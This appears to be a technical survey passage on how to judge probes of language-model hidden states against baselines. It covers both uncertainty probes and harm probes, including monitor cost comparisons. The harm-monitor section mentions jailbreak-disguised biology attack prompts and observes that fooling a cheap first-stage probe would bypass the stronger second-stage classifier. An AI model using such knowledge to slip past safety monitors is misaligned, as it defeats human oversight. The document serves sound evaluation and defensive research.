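An uncertainty probe can be almost perfectly calibrated if it assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy. A harm probe that reacts only to the word "bomb" can score well on a test set where most harmful requests contain that word. A probe's score is therefore weak evidence until researchers compare it with the score of a baseline (a simpler or rival method) on the same cases.

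The right baseline depends on whether the researchers want to show that hidden states hold information that the text and the model's output don't readily provide, or that a monitor is worth deploying. If a probe only matches a second language model reading the same text, the result is not evidence of extra information, but the probe may still be the better monitor because it takes almost no compute to run. Hidden states may also add information but raise AUROC too little to justify building a monitor.

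### Ten baselines

| Baseline | How it works | Rival explanation it tests | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant base rate | Gives every case the share of positives in the training data | The probe is calibrated but can't tell cases apart | None |
| Random or shuffled labels | Trains the same probe on meaningless labels | The probe memorises, or training data overlaps with test data | Retraining the probe |
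| Randomly initialised model | Trains the same probe on an untrained copy of the language model | The signal comes from the input words, not from what the model learned | One forward pass per example for each random copy, during research only |
| Word counts or text embeddings | Trains a classifier on the text alone | The probe reacts to wording | Almost none for counts, one pass of a small model for embeddings |
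| Length and topic | Predicts from the number of tokens, the dataset or the subject | Long prompts or certain subjects are harder, or more often harmful | Almost none |
| Token probabilities | Averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote | The output layer already reveals the uncertainty | None if the system saves them |
| Verbalised confidence | Asks the model to write down a probability | The model can already report its uncertainty | A few more tokens |
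| Asking whether the answer is true | Shows the model its answer and measures the probability of "yes" | The model can recognise its errors when asked | One more pass over the question and answer |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Samples several answers and measures how much they differ | Uncertainty shows up as variation between answers | Several more answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Language model classifier | Has a second model judge the text | A capable reader could judge from the text alone | From under 1% of the main model's computation to more than 100% |

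A text embedding is a vector that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. Token probabilities, verbalised confidence, asking the model whether its answer is true, and agreement between its sampled answers are mainly baselines for uncertainty probes. The usual baseline for a harm probe is a language model classifier.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares medical probes with three of these baselines. One measures the entropy of the model's token probabilities, meaning how widely they spread over possible next tokens. Another draws three extra answers and counts how many agree with the original. The third asks the model whether a statement is correct and computes

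P(True) = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" a probability of 0.1, P(True) is 0.75.

Simple agreement can count differences in wording as uncertainty. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that two answers belong together if each implies the other. Suppose five samples are "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France", "Lyon" and "The city of Lyon". Treating them as five different answers gives an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the entropy to 0.67. This example counts each sample equally, whereas the standard method adds up the model's probabilities within each group.

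### What follows when a probe wins

The argument from a better score to a claim about hidden states has three premises:

1. The probe beats baseline B on new cases.
2. B had access to information I.
3. The comparison was fair.

If all three hold, the hidden states give this kind of probe usable information beyond I.

The word "usable" matters because a language model computes hidden states from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about the prompt than its text does. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses encryption as an example. An encrypted document holds as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, a language model may turn hard-to-use information in a prompt into a form that a linear probe can use.

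The second premise is often weaker than it looks. A probe that beats a word-count baseline may only be using word order, which word counts discard but a small language model could also use. Support for the conclusion therefore depends on how strong the best baseline is.

Hidden states can add information even when a probe trained on them loses to a baseline, because they may help with the cases the baseline gets wrong while doing worse on the rest. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one classifier on the baseline's information alone and another on the same information plus the hidden states, then subtract the first result from the second. They tested this on ELMo, an older language model, by predicting words' parts of speech. For ELMo's last layer, the hidden states alone beat the word's own embedding by 0.16 bits, while adding them to that embedding improved on the embedding alone by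 0.20 bits.

### Random labels and random models

A flexible probe may succeed because it can learn almost anything. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. On ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so the layer barely improved real accuracy but made the probe much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and random accuracy selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

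Selectivity depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the hidden states, as well as on the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control.

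Uncertainty and harm probes usually have one label per question or request, so the probe has no repeated words to memorise. If researchers assign labels at random and keep each question in either the training set or the test set, even a very flexible probe should have an AUROC of about 0.5. A clearly higher score suggests leakage, such as answers to the same question appearing in both sets.

Shuffling labels within groups can test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success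 rate. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

An untrained model tests whether the language model's training produced the signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to emotion in a dead fish. In that paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using hidden states from BERT, an older language model, and from 100 copies with random weights. They computed

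p = (1 + number of random copies scoring at least as well as BERT) / (100 + 1)

Probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing, but none beat probes on copies of BERT with random weights by a statistically significant margin. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review's sentiment. This result would matter to someone claiming that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, but much less to someone who only wanted to sort reviews.

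### Wording, length and topic

Di Cicco's code probe easily beat prompt length, but probes often beat richer text baselines by much less. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe with a baseline that uses eleven features of a model's written reasoning, such as how often it checks its work or backtracks and how long its sentences are. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 on an 8-billion-parameter one, while the probe reached 0.81 on both. The probe's lead was statistically significant but smaller than the margin the researchers were looking for. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features also improved AUROC, so the hidden states held some information that the features lacked.

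*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the first 48 tokens of a model's response to predict whether its final answer would be correct. Adding hidden states to token probabilities raised AUROC considerably, but most of this gain disappeared once the baseline also included six features of the question, leaving about 0.05. The researcher then tried a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and gives less weight to common ones. With question difficulty in both baselines, hidden states improved on this classifier by only 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.050.

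The same experiment compared correct and wrong responses to the same question, which rules out differences in difficulty between questions. Over 237 such pairs, the word-count classifier picked the correct response 76% of the time and the probe 71%. But *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes predicted problem difficulty better than either TF-IDF (weighted word counts) or length.

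Topic can inflate results when researchers combine several datasets. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right in one dataset and 10% in another of the same size. A score that only identifies the dataset has an AUROC of 0.90 across both datasets but 0.5 within each. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) therefore computes AUROC within each dataset and averages the results. Combining datasets can also hide poor calibration. For several output-based scores, recalibration lowered ECE on the combined data to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

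Even when a probe performs well within datasets, it may be detecting how difficult each question is, which a probe on another model's hidden states might predict equally well. For harm probes, it is especially important to check whether wording explains the result, because short sequences of words can distinguish many harmful test sets from harmless ones.

### Give both sides the same labels

The most common unfair comparison is between a probe trained on thousands of labelled answers and a baseline that has seen none. Suppose the baseline is the confidence the model writes down, which is 0.9 for 500 answers, of which 350 are correct, and 0.6 for another 500, of which 150 are correct. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25.

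A trained probe gives 0.7 to 500 answers and 0.3 to the rest, and again 350 and 150 are correct. Its ECE is 0, so it seems far better. But recalibrating the model's stated confidence on the labels used for the probe would turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.3. Assuming the labelled examples have the same proportions as the test, the result is a tie:

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
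| Raw verbalised confidence | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.70 |
| Recalibrated verbalised confidence | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Trained probe | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The probe and the baseline had equal AUROCs, so the probe's lower ECE may mean only that it was fitted to labels and the baseline wasn't. Recalibrating on labels can bring even a useless score's ECE close to zero. If the hidden states were much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, the probe would normally have a higher AUROC too.

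Equal AUROCs don't prove that the hidden states add nothing, because the probe and the model may make different mistakes. Adding their scores together raises AUROC from 0.70 to 0.78 if the scores are independent among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, but changes nothing if both rank the answers in the same order. Researchers can check whether the hidden states add anything by combining the scores, as in conditional probing.

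*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with the stated confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. The AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. However, the probe was trained on labels and the stated confidence had not been recalibrated, so recalibrating it might have removed most or all of the probe's lead.

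Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the baselines on competition mathematics. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence well, the recalibrated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best baseline. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe was better on both measures, and the best recalibrated baseline still had an ECE of 0.270, compared with 0.083 for the probe. Recalibration doesn't always make a baseline well calibrated, particularly when the test problems differ from those used to fit the recalibration.

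Which method does best can also depend on the metric. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* recalibrated two probes and four output-based scores for Qwen3.5-9B. Before recalibration, a small neural network probe had the lowest ECE, 0.125. Afterwards, all four output-based scores had an ECE below 0.04, and the best of them had fallen from 0.250 to 0.016. The linear probe had the lowest Brier score both before and after, but its lead over the best output-based score shrank from 0.024 to 0.003.

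None of this requires extra labels. A developer who has enough labels to train a probe also has enough to recalibrate its rivals.

### Tuning, thresholds and error bars

The probe and the baseline should also get similar tuning. Trying 36 layers for the probe but only one wording for the confidence question favours the probe, especially if the researchers choose the layer by its test score. Sarfati and colleagues tested all 756 combinations of 36 layers, three pooling rules and seven positions in the reasoning on their forecasting test set. They say they chose their probe because it scored best in these tests, so its AUROC is probably slightly too high. For two other models, they chose the layer using a separate validation set.

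For harm probes, comparing detection rates means little unless the false-positive rates match. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks while flagging 2% of harmless requests isn't necessarily better than one that catches 85% while flagging 0.1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, before comparing how many attacks each one missed.

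Results also vary with the random seed, which controls the order of the training examples, among other things. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged results for their trained classifiers over three orderings. A single run can't show whether a one-point lead would hold with a different ordering.

Error bars need to account for related cases. The forecasting test had 3,020 forecasts, but they were ten attempts at each of 302 questions. If all ten attempts at a question always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 302 independent results, and the true standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times the naive one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for an average score:

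SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of two different cases in the same group, such as two answers to one question. The average score is s̄, and n is the number of cases. The sum covers every such pair in both orders. If scores in a group tend to be above or below average together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one.

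Because AUROC isn't a simple average, researchers usually use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the AUROC difference between the probe and the baseline. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep all the answers to each one, and compute the difference. They repeat this perhaps 2,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. For harm probes, they should draw whole conversations, or all the variants of one harmful request together.

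Computing the difference within each draw is important because the probe and the baseline tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.02² + 0.02² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02) = 0.013

Ignoring the correlation gives 0.028. A lead of 0.03 is statistically significant with the first figure but not with the second.

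### Comparing monitors at equal cost

A developer choosing a harm monitor needs to know how well each option detects harm for a given amount of computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this for requests about biological weapons by comparing probes on a large Claude model with separate classifiers of several sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained the probes and classifiers on the same set of about 70,000 prompts.

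About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions disguised with ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates, including some disguises absent from training. Another 2,500 were successful attempts to get a harmful response, made by people hired or invited to break an earlier safety system. Many of the harmless prompts looked harmful, so false-positive rates were higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. The evaluation used a version of AUROC with a logarithmic scale for false-positive rates, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

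| Monitor | Cost (% of main model) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average hidden state | 0.1 | Worse than the XS classifier |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1 | Between the S and M classifiers |
| XS classifier | 0.6 | Worst of the separate classifiers |
| S classifier | 2 | Better than XS |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | Between the S and M classifiers |
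| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25 | Similar to the L classifier |
| M classifier | 9 | Better than S |
| L classifier | 25 | Better than M |

The compute figures for the first two probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, but a linear probe clearly takes little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A classifier with one billion weights needs roughly two billion operations, over 5,000 times as many.

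The moving-average probe outperformed a separate classifier that used 20 times as much compute. The probe with an added question did about equally well, but it used 3% as much compute as the main model, and a separate classifier using that much would be expected to perform about the same. Probes were therefore not always more efficient than separate classifiers. Retraining the last layer matched a classifier that used about six times as much compute.

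Developers can also use a cheap monitor to decide which prompts an expensive one should check. The total cost is then

cost = cost of first monitor + f × cost of second monitor

where f is the share of harmless prompts sent to the second monitor. In this study, the second monitor was a fully retrained copy of the largest model, with a cost of 100%. On a budget of 5%, the moving-average probe leaves enough to check 4.9% of harmless prompts, while the retrained layer leaves enough for only 0.75%. The probe was the better first stage on budgets below 5%. With somewhat more computation, either one cut the cost of the largest classifier by more than ten times without a significant loss of detection.

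These results support using probes as monitors that need little compute, but they don't show that hidden states hold information beyond the text. The larger classifiers were given the same prompts and did better than the probes. The comparison with small classifiers is also limited, because longer training could improve them without increasing the compute needed to run them. Nobody in the study attacked the probes directly. The people who wrote the attacks were trying to beat a different system, and someone who learned to fool the probe in the first stage would never face the larger classifier in the second.

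## Estimating whether an answer is correct

Papers on uncertainty probes use "uncertainty" for at least four things. It can mean the chance that a particular response is wrong, the chance that the model usually gets the question wrong, disagreement in meaning between several answers to the same question, or ambiguity in the question itself. A probe that predicts one of these well may be useless for predicting another.

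### Four targets

A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the output layer's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Here are four imaginary cases with ten sampled answers each:

| Question | Ten answers | Is one response correct? | Expected accuracy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
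| Capital of Australia, first model | Canberra 10 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Capital of Australia, second model | Sydney 10 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of Australia, third model | Canberra 7, Sydney 3 | Depends on the draw | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| "When did the war end?" | 1918 5, 1945 5 | Depends on which war | Depends on which war | 0.69 |

The second model is wrong every time, but its answers agree, so its semantic entropy is 0. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy would give this model's answer the same score as the first model's. In the last case, the entropy is high even though the model may be able to give both dates correctly. Asking the user which war they mean would solve this, while looking up more facts wouldn't.

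A probe for ambiguity needs labels that describe the question, such as whether several people understood it the same way, and correctness labels can't replace them. Radharapu and colleagues want calibrated scores to reveal cases where people reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. But if a probe gives a judge's verdict a 0.6 probability of being correct, it could be calibrated because 60% of people share the judge's preference, or because everyone agrees on the better response and the judge picks it only 60% of the time. The score doesn't distinguish these cases.

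### Before the answer and after it

Developers can take the hidden state from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or from the end of the answer. The first approach dates back to P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", which Kadavath and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict the share of sampled answers that would be correct. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from before or after a single answer to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training these probes requires several sampled answers per question but no answer key, and using them requires only one forward pass.

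Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish response calibration, where the target is whether one response is correct, from capability calibration, where the target is the model's expected accuracy on the question. The two targets have a simple relationship. Let μ be the expected accuracy on a question, C the correctness of one sampled response (1 or 0), and s a score fixed before the model answers. Averaged over possible responses,

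mean of (s − C)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The left side is the expected Brier score for a single response, and (s − μ)² is the Brier score for capability. The third model in the table has a μ of 0.7, so a score of 0.7 has a capability error of 0 and an expected response error of 0.21, while a score of 0.5 has errors of 0.04 and 0.25. The difference is 0.21 in both cases because μ(1 − μ) doesn't depend on the score.

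If a probe uses only the question, the best score it can give is μ, the model's expected accuracy on that question, whichever target the developer chooses. Labels from single responses are noisier versions of μ. Yang and colleagues trained probes on expected accuracies estimated from 100 responses per question, then repeated this with ten responses per question on two datasets, TriviaQA and the school mathematics set GSM8K. The probes trained on ten-response estimates had Brier scores that were about the same or better on both datasets for all three models.

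A probe that uses the finished answer can do better than 0.21 on the third model's question, since it could score "Canberra" near 1 and "Sydney" near 0. This helps when deciding whether to show a particular answer, but it can be misleading when planning further attempts.

If a model is right 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Someone who judges from a single wrong response would estimate 0%. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 500 competition mathematics problems, comparing an estimator given the correctness of one sampled response with a probe trained on expected accuracy. For a single attempt, their mean squared errors were similar, at 0.054 and 0.047. For 64 attempts, the first estimator's error rose to 0.154 and the probe's fell to 0.013.

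Expected accuracy, μ, also helps a system divide a limited number of attempts between questions. After k planned attempts at a question, adding another raises the chance of success by μ(1 − μ)^k. A second attempt adds 0.09 when μ is 0.9, 0.21 when μ is 0.3 and only 0.01 when μ is 0.01, so the extra attempts should mostly go to moderately difficult questions. The system has to divide the attempts before it generates the answers, so it can't use scores that need a finished answer.

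### Recalibration changes the winner

Yang and colleagues compared probes with verbalised confidence and a version of P(True) on seven datasets of trivia, mathematics and exam questions. The probe was linear and took the hidden state of the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. Because they were measuring capability, they showed the model only the question, and for P(True) they asked whether it could answer correctly. They recalibrated both baselines with isotonic regression on the probe's training questions.

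Here is how often the probe beat both recalibrated baselines:

| Model | Lower Brier score | Lower ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 7 of 7 datasets | 4 of 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Recalibrating Qwen3-8B's verbalised confidence removed the probe's apparent advantage on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Before recalibration, verbalised confidence had a Brier score of 0.467, compared with 0.031 for the probe. Recalibration lowered it to 0.027, slightly better than the probe. The model got only 3.1% of the questions right, so always predicting 3.1% would have scored at most 0.030, and the probe's low score reflects little more than the difficulty of the dataset.

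On the competition mathematics problems, Olmo's probe scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the model's expected accuracy, while neither recalibrated baseline exceeded 0.19. Qwen3-8B's probe also beat the baselines on these problems, 0.71 against 0.40. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its correlation was −0.01, so it ranked questions no better than chance. The small training set of 348 questions may be part of the reason, although Olmo's probe reached 0.40 with the same questions.

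The results for gpt-oss-20b may be due to the extra computation its baselines use. The model writes out reasoning before it gives a confidence or a yes-or-no answer, and may partly solve the problem while doing so. The probe takes less computation than generating one token. A developer who needs a score before the model reasons may still prefer the probe, even though the model's verbalised confidence is more accurate.

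These figures are for probes trained and tested on similar questions. A probe for gpt-oss-20b trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.80 on SimpleQA. The model's accuracy was about 96% on the mathematics test and 4% on SimpleQA, so always predicting 96% would have scored about as badly on SimpleQA.

### What the answer adds

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) compares probes applied before and after the model answers, using five open models and nine datasets. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which means they always chose the most probable token. Expected accuracy on each question is then either 0 or 1, so the response and capability targets are the same. Any gain from waiting for the answer must therefore come from information that appears, or becomes easier for a linear probe to use, while the model works on the answer, rather than from seeing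 which answer the model happened to draw.

Kale also tried to get some of this gain without waiting. The method, called distillation, first trains a probe on hidden states from after the answer. A second probe then learns to predict the first one's scores from hidden states before the answer, by minimising the squared difference. Once trained, the second probe needs only the question. The average AUROCs were:

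| Subject | Before the answer | Before the answer, distilled | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Distillation can't give the second probe information about an answer the model hasn't generated yet. With unlimited data and a calibrated first probe, distillation should produce the same scores as training the second probe directly on correctness. It helps when data are scarce because a score such as 0.8 is a less noisy target than a label of 1 or 0.

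Kale reports that distilled probes had a lower ECE than directly trained ones, even with 25 training examples each. However, the distilled probes learned from an earlier probe trained on the full set of about 1,000 labelled examples, so they benefited from far more than 25 labels. The comparison shows that distillation transfers the benefit of those labels efficiently, but not that 25 labels are enough.

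Verbalised confidence also predicted correctness better when given after the answer. On mathematics, its average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 for the open models. Kale's best probes beat the open models' verbalised confidence by 0.05 to 0.15 AUROC, depending on the subject and on when the estimate was made. Kale didn't recalibrate verbalised confidence, so the probes' lower ECE is weaker evidence of their advantage than their higher AUROC.

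According to Kale, scoring after the model answers takes about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as scoring the question alone, because the model has to generate the answer first. If a system is going to generate the answer anyway, a linear probe at the end adds almost no compute.

### Probes on language model judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges that decide which of two responses is better, for example to produce training data for other models. Radharapu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate whether the judge's verdict is correct. The judge first writes its reasoning, including any doubts, and then its verdict. The probe takes as input the last token's hidden state from a layer near the middle of the model. It is a linear regression with its output clipped to between 0 and 1, trained with the Brier score as its loss.

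The researchers trained each probe on 4,000 labelled comparisons from the PPE collection. Half came from PPE Correctness, where one response is objectively right, and half from PPE Preference, where the label is a human preference. They tested the probes on the rest of PPE and on two other collections, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

One baseline was the confidence the judge wrote down, from 0 to 100. The other two needed ten verdicts on each comparison. Self-consistency uses the share of the ten that agree with a given verdict as its confidence, while the majority baseline takes the most common verdict and uses its share. These are the ECEs for Llama 70B:

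| Method | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Self-consistency | 0.208 | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Majority | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe was far better calibrated on the first three tests and used about a tenth as much computation as the two sampling methods. On RewardBench, it was worse calibrated than all three baselines. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to RewardBench being easier, since high accuracy suits overconfident baselines better than a cautious probe.

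The paper's own results suggest that easy questions alone don't explain the probe's poor calibration on RewardBench. The Qwen 32B judge was right 93.8% of the time on RewardBench and 95.6% of the time on the mathematics part of PPE Correctness, so if easy questions were the only problem, the probe should have done badly on both. But its ECE was 0.106 on RewardBench and only 0.032 on the mathematics part, which shows that it could give high scores to easy questions from the collection it was trained on. The judge's verbalised confidence was well calibrated on both, with ECEs of 0.027 on RewardBench and 0.036 on the mathematics part.

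The explanation therefore accounts for why verbalised confidence did well, but only partly for why the probe did badly. Distribution shift probably matters too, since the probe may not identify easy comparisons from a new source. The GPT-OSS 20B judge is an exception, because its probe was also worse than verbalised confidence on the PPE mathematics, with an ECE of 0.079 against 0.012.

The probe's confidence also depends on its training loss. In a separate experiment with Llama 70B, replacing the Brier loss with cross-entropy lowered the probe's ECE on RewardBench from 0.120 to 0.065 but raised it on PPE Correctness from 0.037 to 0.150. Cross-entropy may have made the probe overconfident, since each hidden state of Llama 70B has 8,192 numbers and there were only 4,000 training examples. These ECE figures are also unstable. With the Brier loss, the probe's ECE on RewardBench was 0.120 in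 this experiment and 0.067 in the main results, a difference larger than the gap between the probe and verbalised confidence.

The researchers did not fit any of the baselines to the 4,000 labels. They tried different prompts for verbalised confidence and different temperatures and numbers of samples for the other two baselines, but did not recalibrate any of the three. On JudgeBench, where they also measured AUROC, the probe for Llama 70B scored 0.581 and verbalised confidence 0.580. For Qwen 32B the figures were 0.712 and 0.692. Because these scores are so close, most of the probe's advantage in ECE on JudgeBench could come from having been fitted to labels. An AUROC of 0.58 is also only slightly better than guessing, so even if the Llama 70B probe is well calibrated, it is of little help in choosing which verdicts a person should check.

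Radharapu and colleagues also found that verdicts above a high confidence threshold were more accurate when the confidence came from the probe than when the model verbalised it, though fewer verdicts passed. A stricter threshold on verbalised confidence would also raise accuracy and pass fewer verdicts, so the comparison would have to keep the same number of verdicts from each method to show that the probe selects better ones.

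### Forecasting the news

Sarfati and colleagues had models answer forecasting questions, such as where a court hearing will take place, after reading a few news articles. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was right about 37% of the time, but its average confidence was about 50%. Changing the temperature hardly affected either figure until the temperature was very high.

A forecast comes with a long piece of written reasoning, so the probe needs a pooling rule to turn many hidden states into one input. Sarfati and colleagues compared three. For hidden states h_1 to h_N,

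mean pooling: (1/N) · Σ h_i

attention pooling: Σ a_i · h_i, where a_i = exp(q·h_i) / Σ exp(q·h_j)

covariance pooling: (1/N) · Σ (Lᵀh_i)(Rᵀh_i)ᵀ

Mean pooling gives every token the same weight. Attention pooling learns a vector q that gives some tokens more weight than others. Covariance pooling learns two matrices, L and R, that each reduce a token's hidden state to a list of 64 numbers. For each token, it multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second. It then averages each product over the tokens and passes the resulting 4,096 averages to a final linear layer.

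To see what the products add, suppose each list has only one number. In one text the two tokens give the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in another they give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The averages are zero in both texts, so mean pooling gives the same result for both. The average product is 1 in the first text and −1 in the second. Using products makes the probe larger, with more than half a million weights instead of about 4,000.

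Attention and covariance probes ranked forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were overconfident, so the researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21, applied at the end of the reasoning. Its AUROC was practically the same as that of verbalised confidence (0.756 against 0.758), but it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093.

Verbalised confidence was scored without recalibration, which could have changed its score. It was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but too high above that. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Isotonic regression fitted on the probe's training data could correct this overconfidence.

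With ten bins and 3,020 independent forecasts, perfectly calibrated scores could have an ECE of up to about 0.02 by chance. If all ten attempts at each question succeeded or failed together, that figure could reach about 0.06. The probe's ECE of 0.044 lies between these two values. Recalibrated verbalised confidence could therefore plausibly have matched the probe, so the experiment is poor evidence that the hidden states hold better information about correctness than the model's stated confidence.

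The evidence is a little stronger on questions from other sources. On sports questions, the ECE was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for verbalised confidence, and on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage it was 0.140 and 0.178. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.587 on the Al Jazeera questions, and recalibration can do little to improve such a poor ranking. But the probe was also poorly calibrated on these questions.

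Two other models, neither trained specially for forecasting, gave the probes a clearer advantage:

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, verbalised | ECE, probe | ECE, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes ranked forecasts better than the stated confidence did, and recalibrating the stated confidence couldn't explain the difference. However, GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during its reasoning, so the probe could use the draft. On the 423 forecasts without such a draft, the probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). For GLM-4.5-Air, the lead was 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) after the researchers removed forecasts that stated a probability during the reasoning. This is the best evidence in the study that hidden states held information missing from the stated confidence.

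Much of this information seems to exist before the reasoning starts. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, probes at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76. When a 32-billion-parameter version answered without reasoning, its answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning on 67% of the questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

The mathematics test did include recalibrated baselines. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 problems from one collection and tested them on 580 solutions to problems from two American competitions. The probes used the hidden state from just before the final answer. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.143, with a 95% interval from 0.090 to 0.197. But the only baselines for that model were token probabilities, because the researchers hadn't asked it for its confidence. The large gap in ECE reported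 earlier, 0.083 against 0.270, is therefore not evidence that the probe beats recalibrated verbalised confidence.

Recalibrated verbalised confidence was available only for the version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence well. For that model, it had a lower ECE than the probe, but the probe had a higher AUROC. The probe is therefore the better choice for deciding which of that model's solutions to check, while recalibrated verbalised confidence is better for assigning a probability to each one.

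### Against recalibrated token probabilities

Subramani and colleagues gave their baselines the same training data as their probes. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, calls to software tools, and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers. Their main baseline took the probability the model assigned to its whole output (the product of its token probabilities) and recalibrated it with a moving average of outcomes for training examples with similar probabilities.

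The probes, called ACUTE estimators, were random forests rather than linear classifiers. Each forest averaged the predictions of 500 decision trees, which split the examples by whether particular input values were above or below a threshold. The inputs were the hidden states of one layer, averaged over the output tokens, and the model's raw output probability. Removing that probability from two versions of the estimator changed the area under EURO, the measure of how useful a score is for decisions, by at most 0.002, so the results depend almost entirely on the hidden states.

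| Task | Smooth ECE, baseline | Smooth ECE, probe | Area under EURO, baseline | Area under EURO, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
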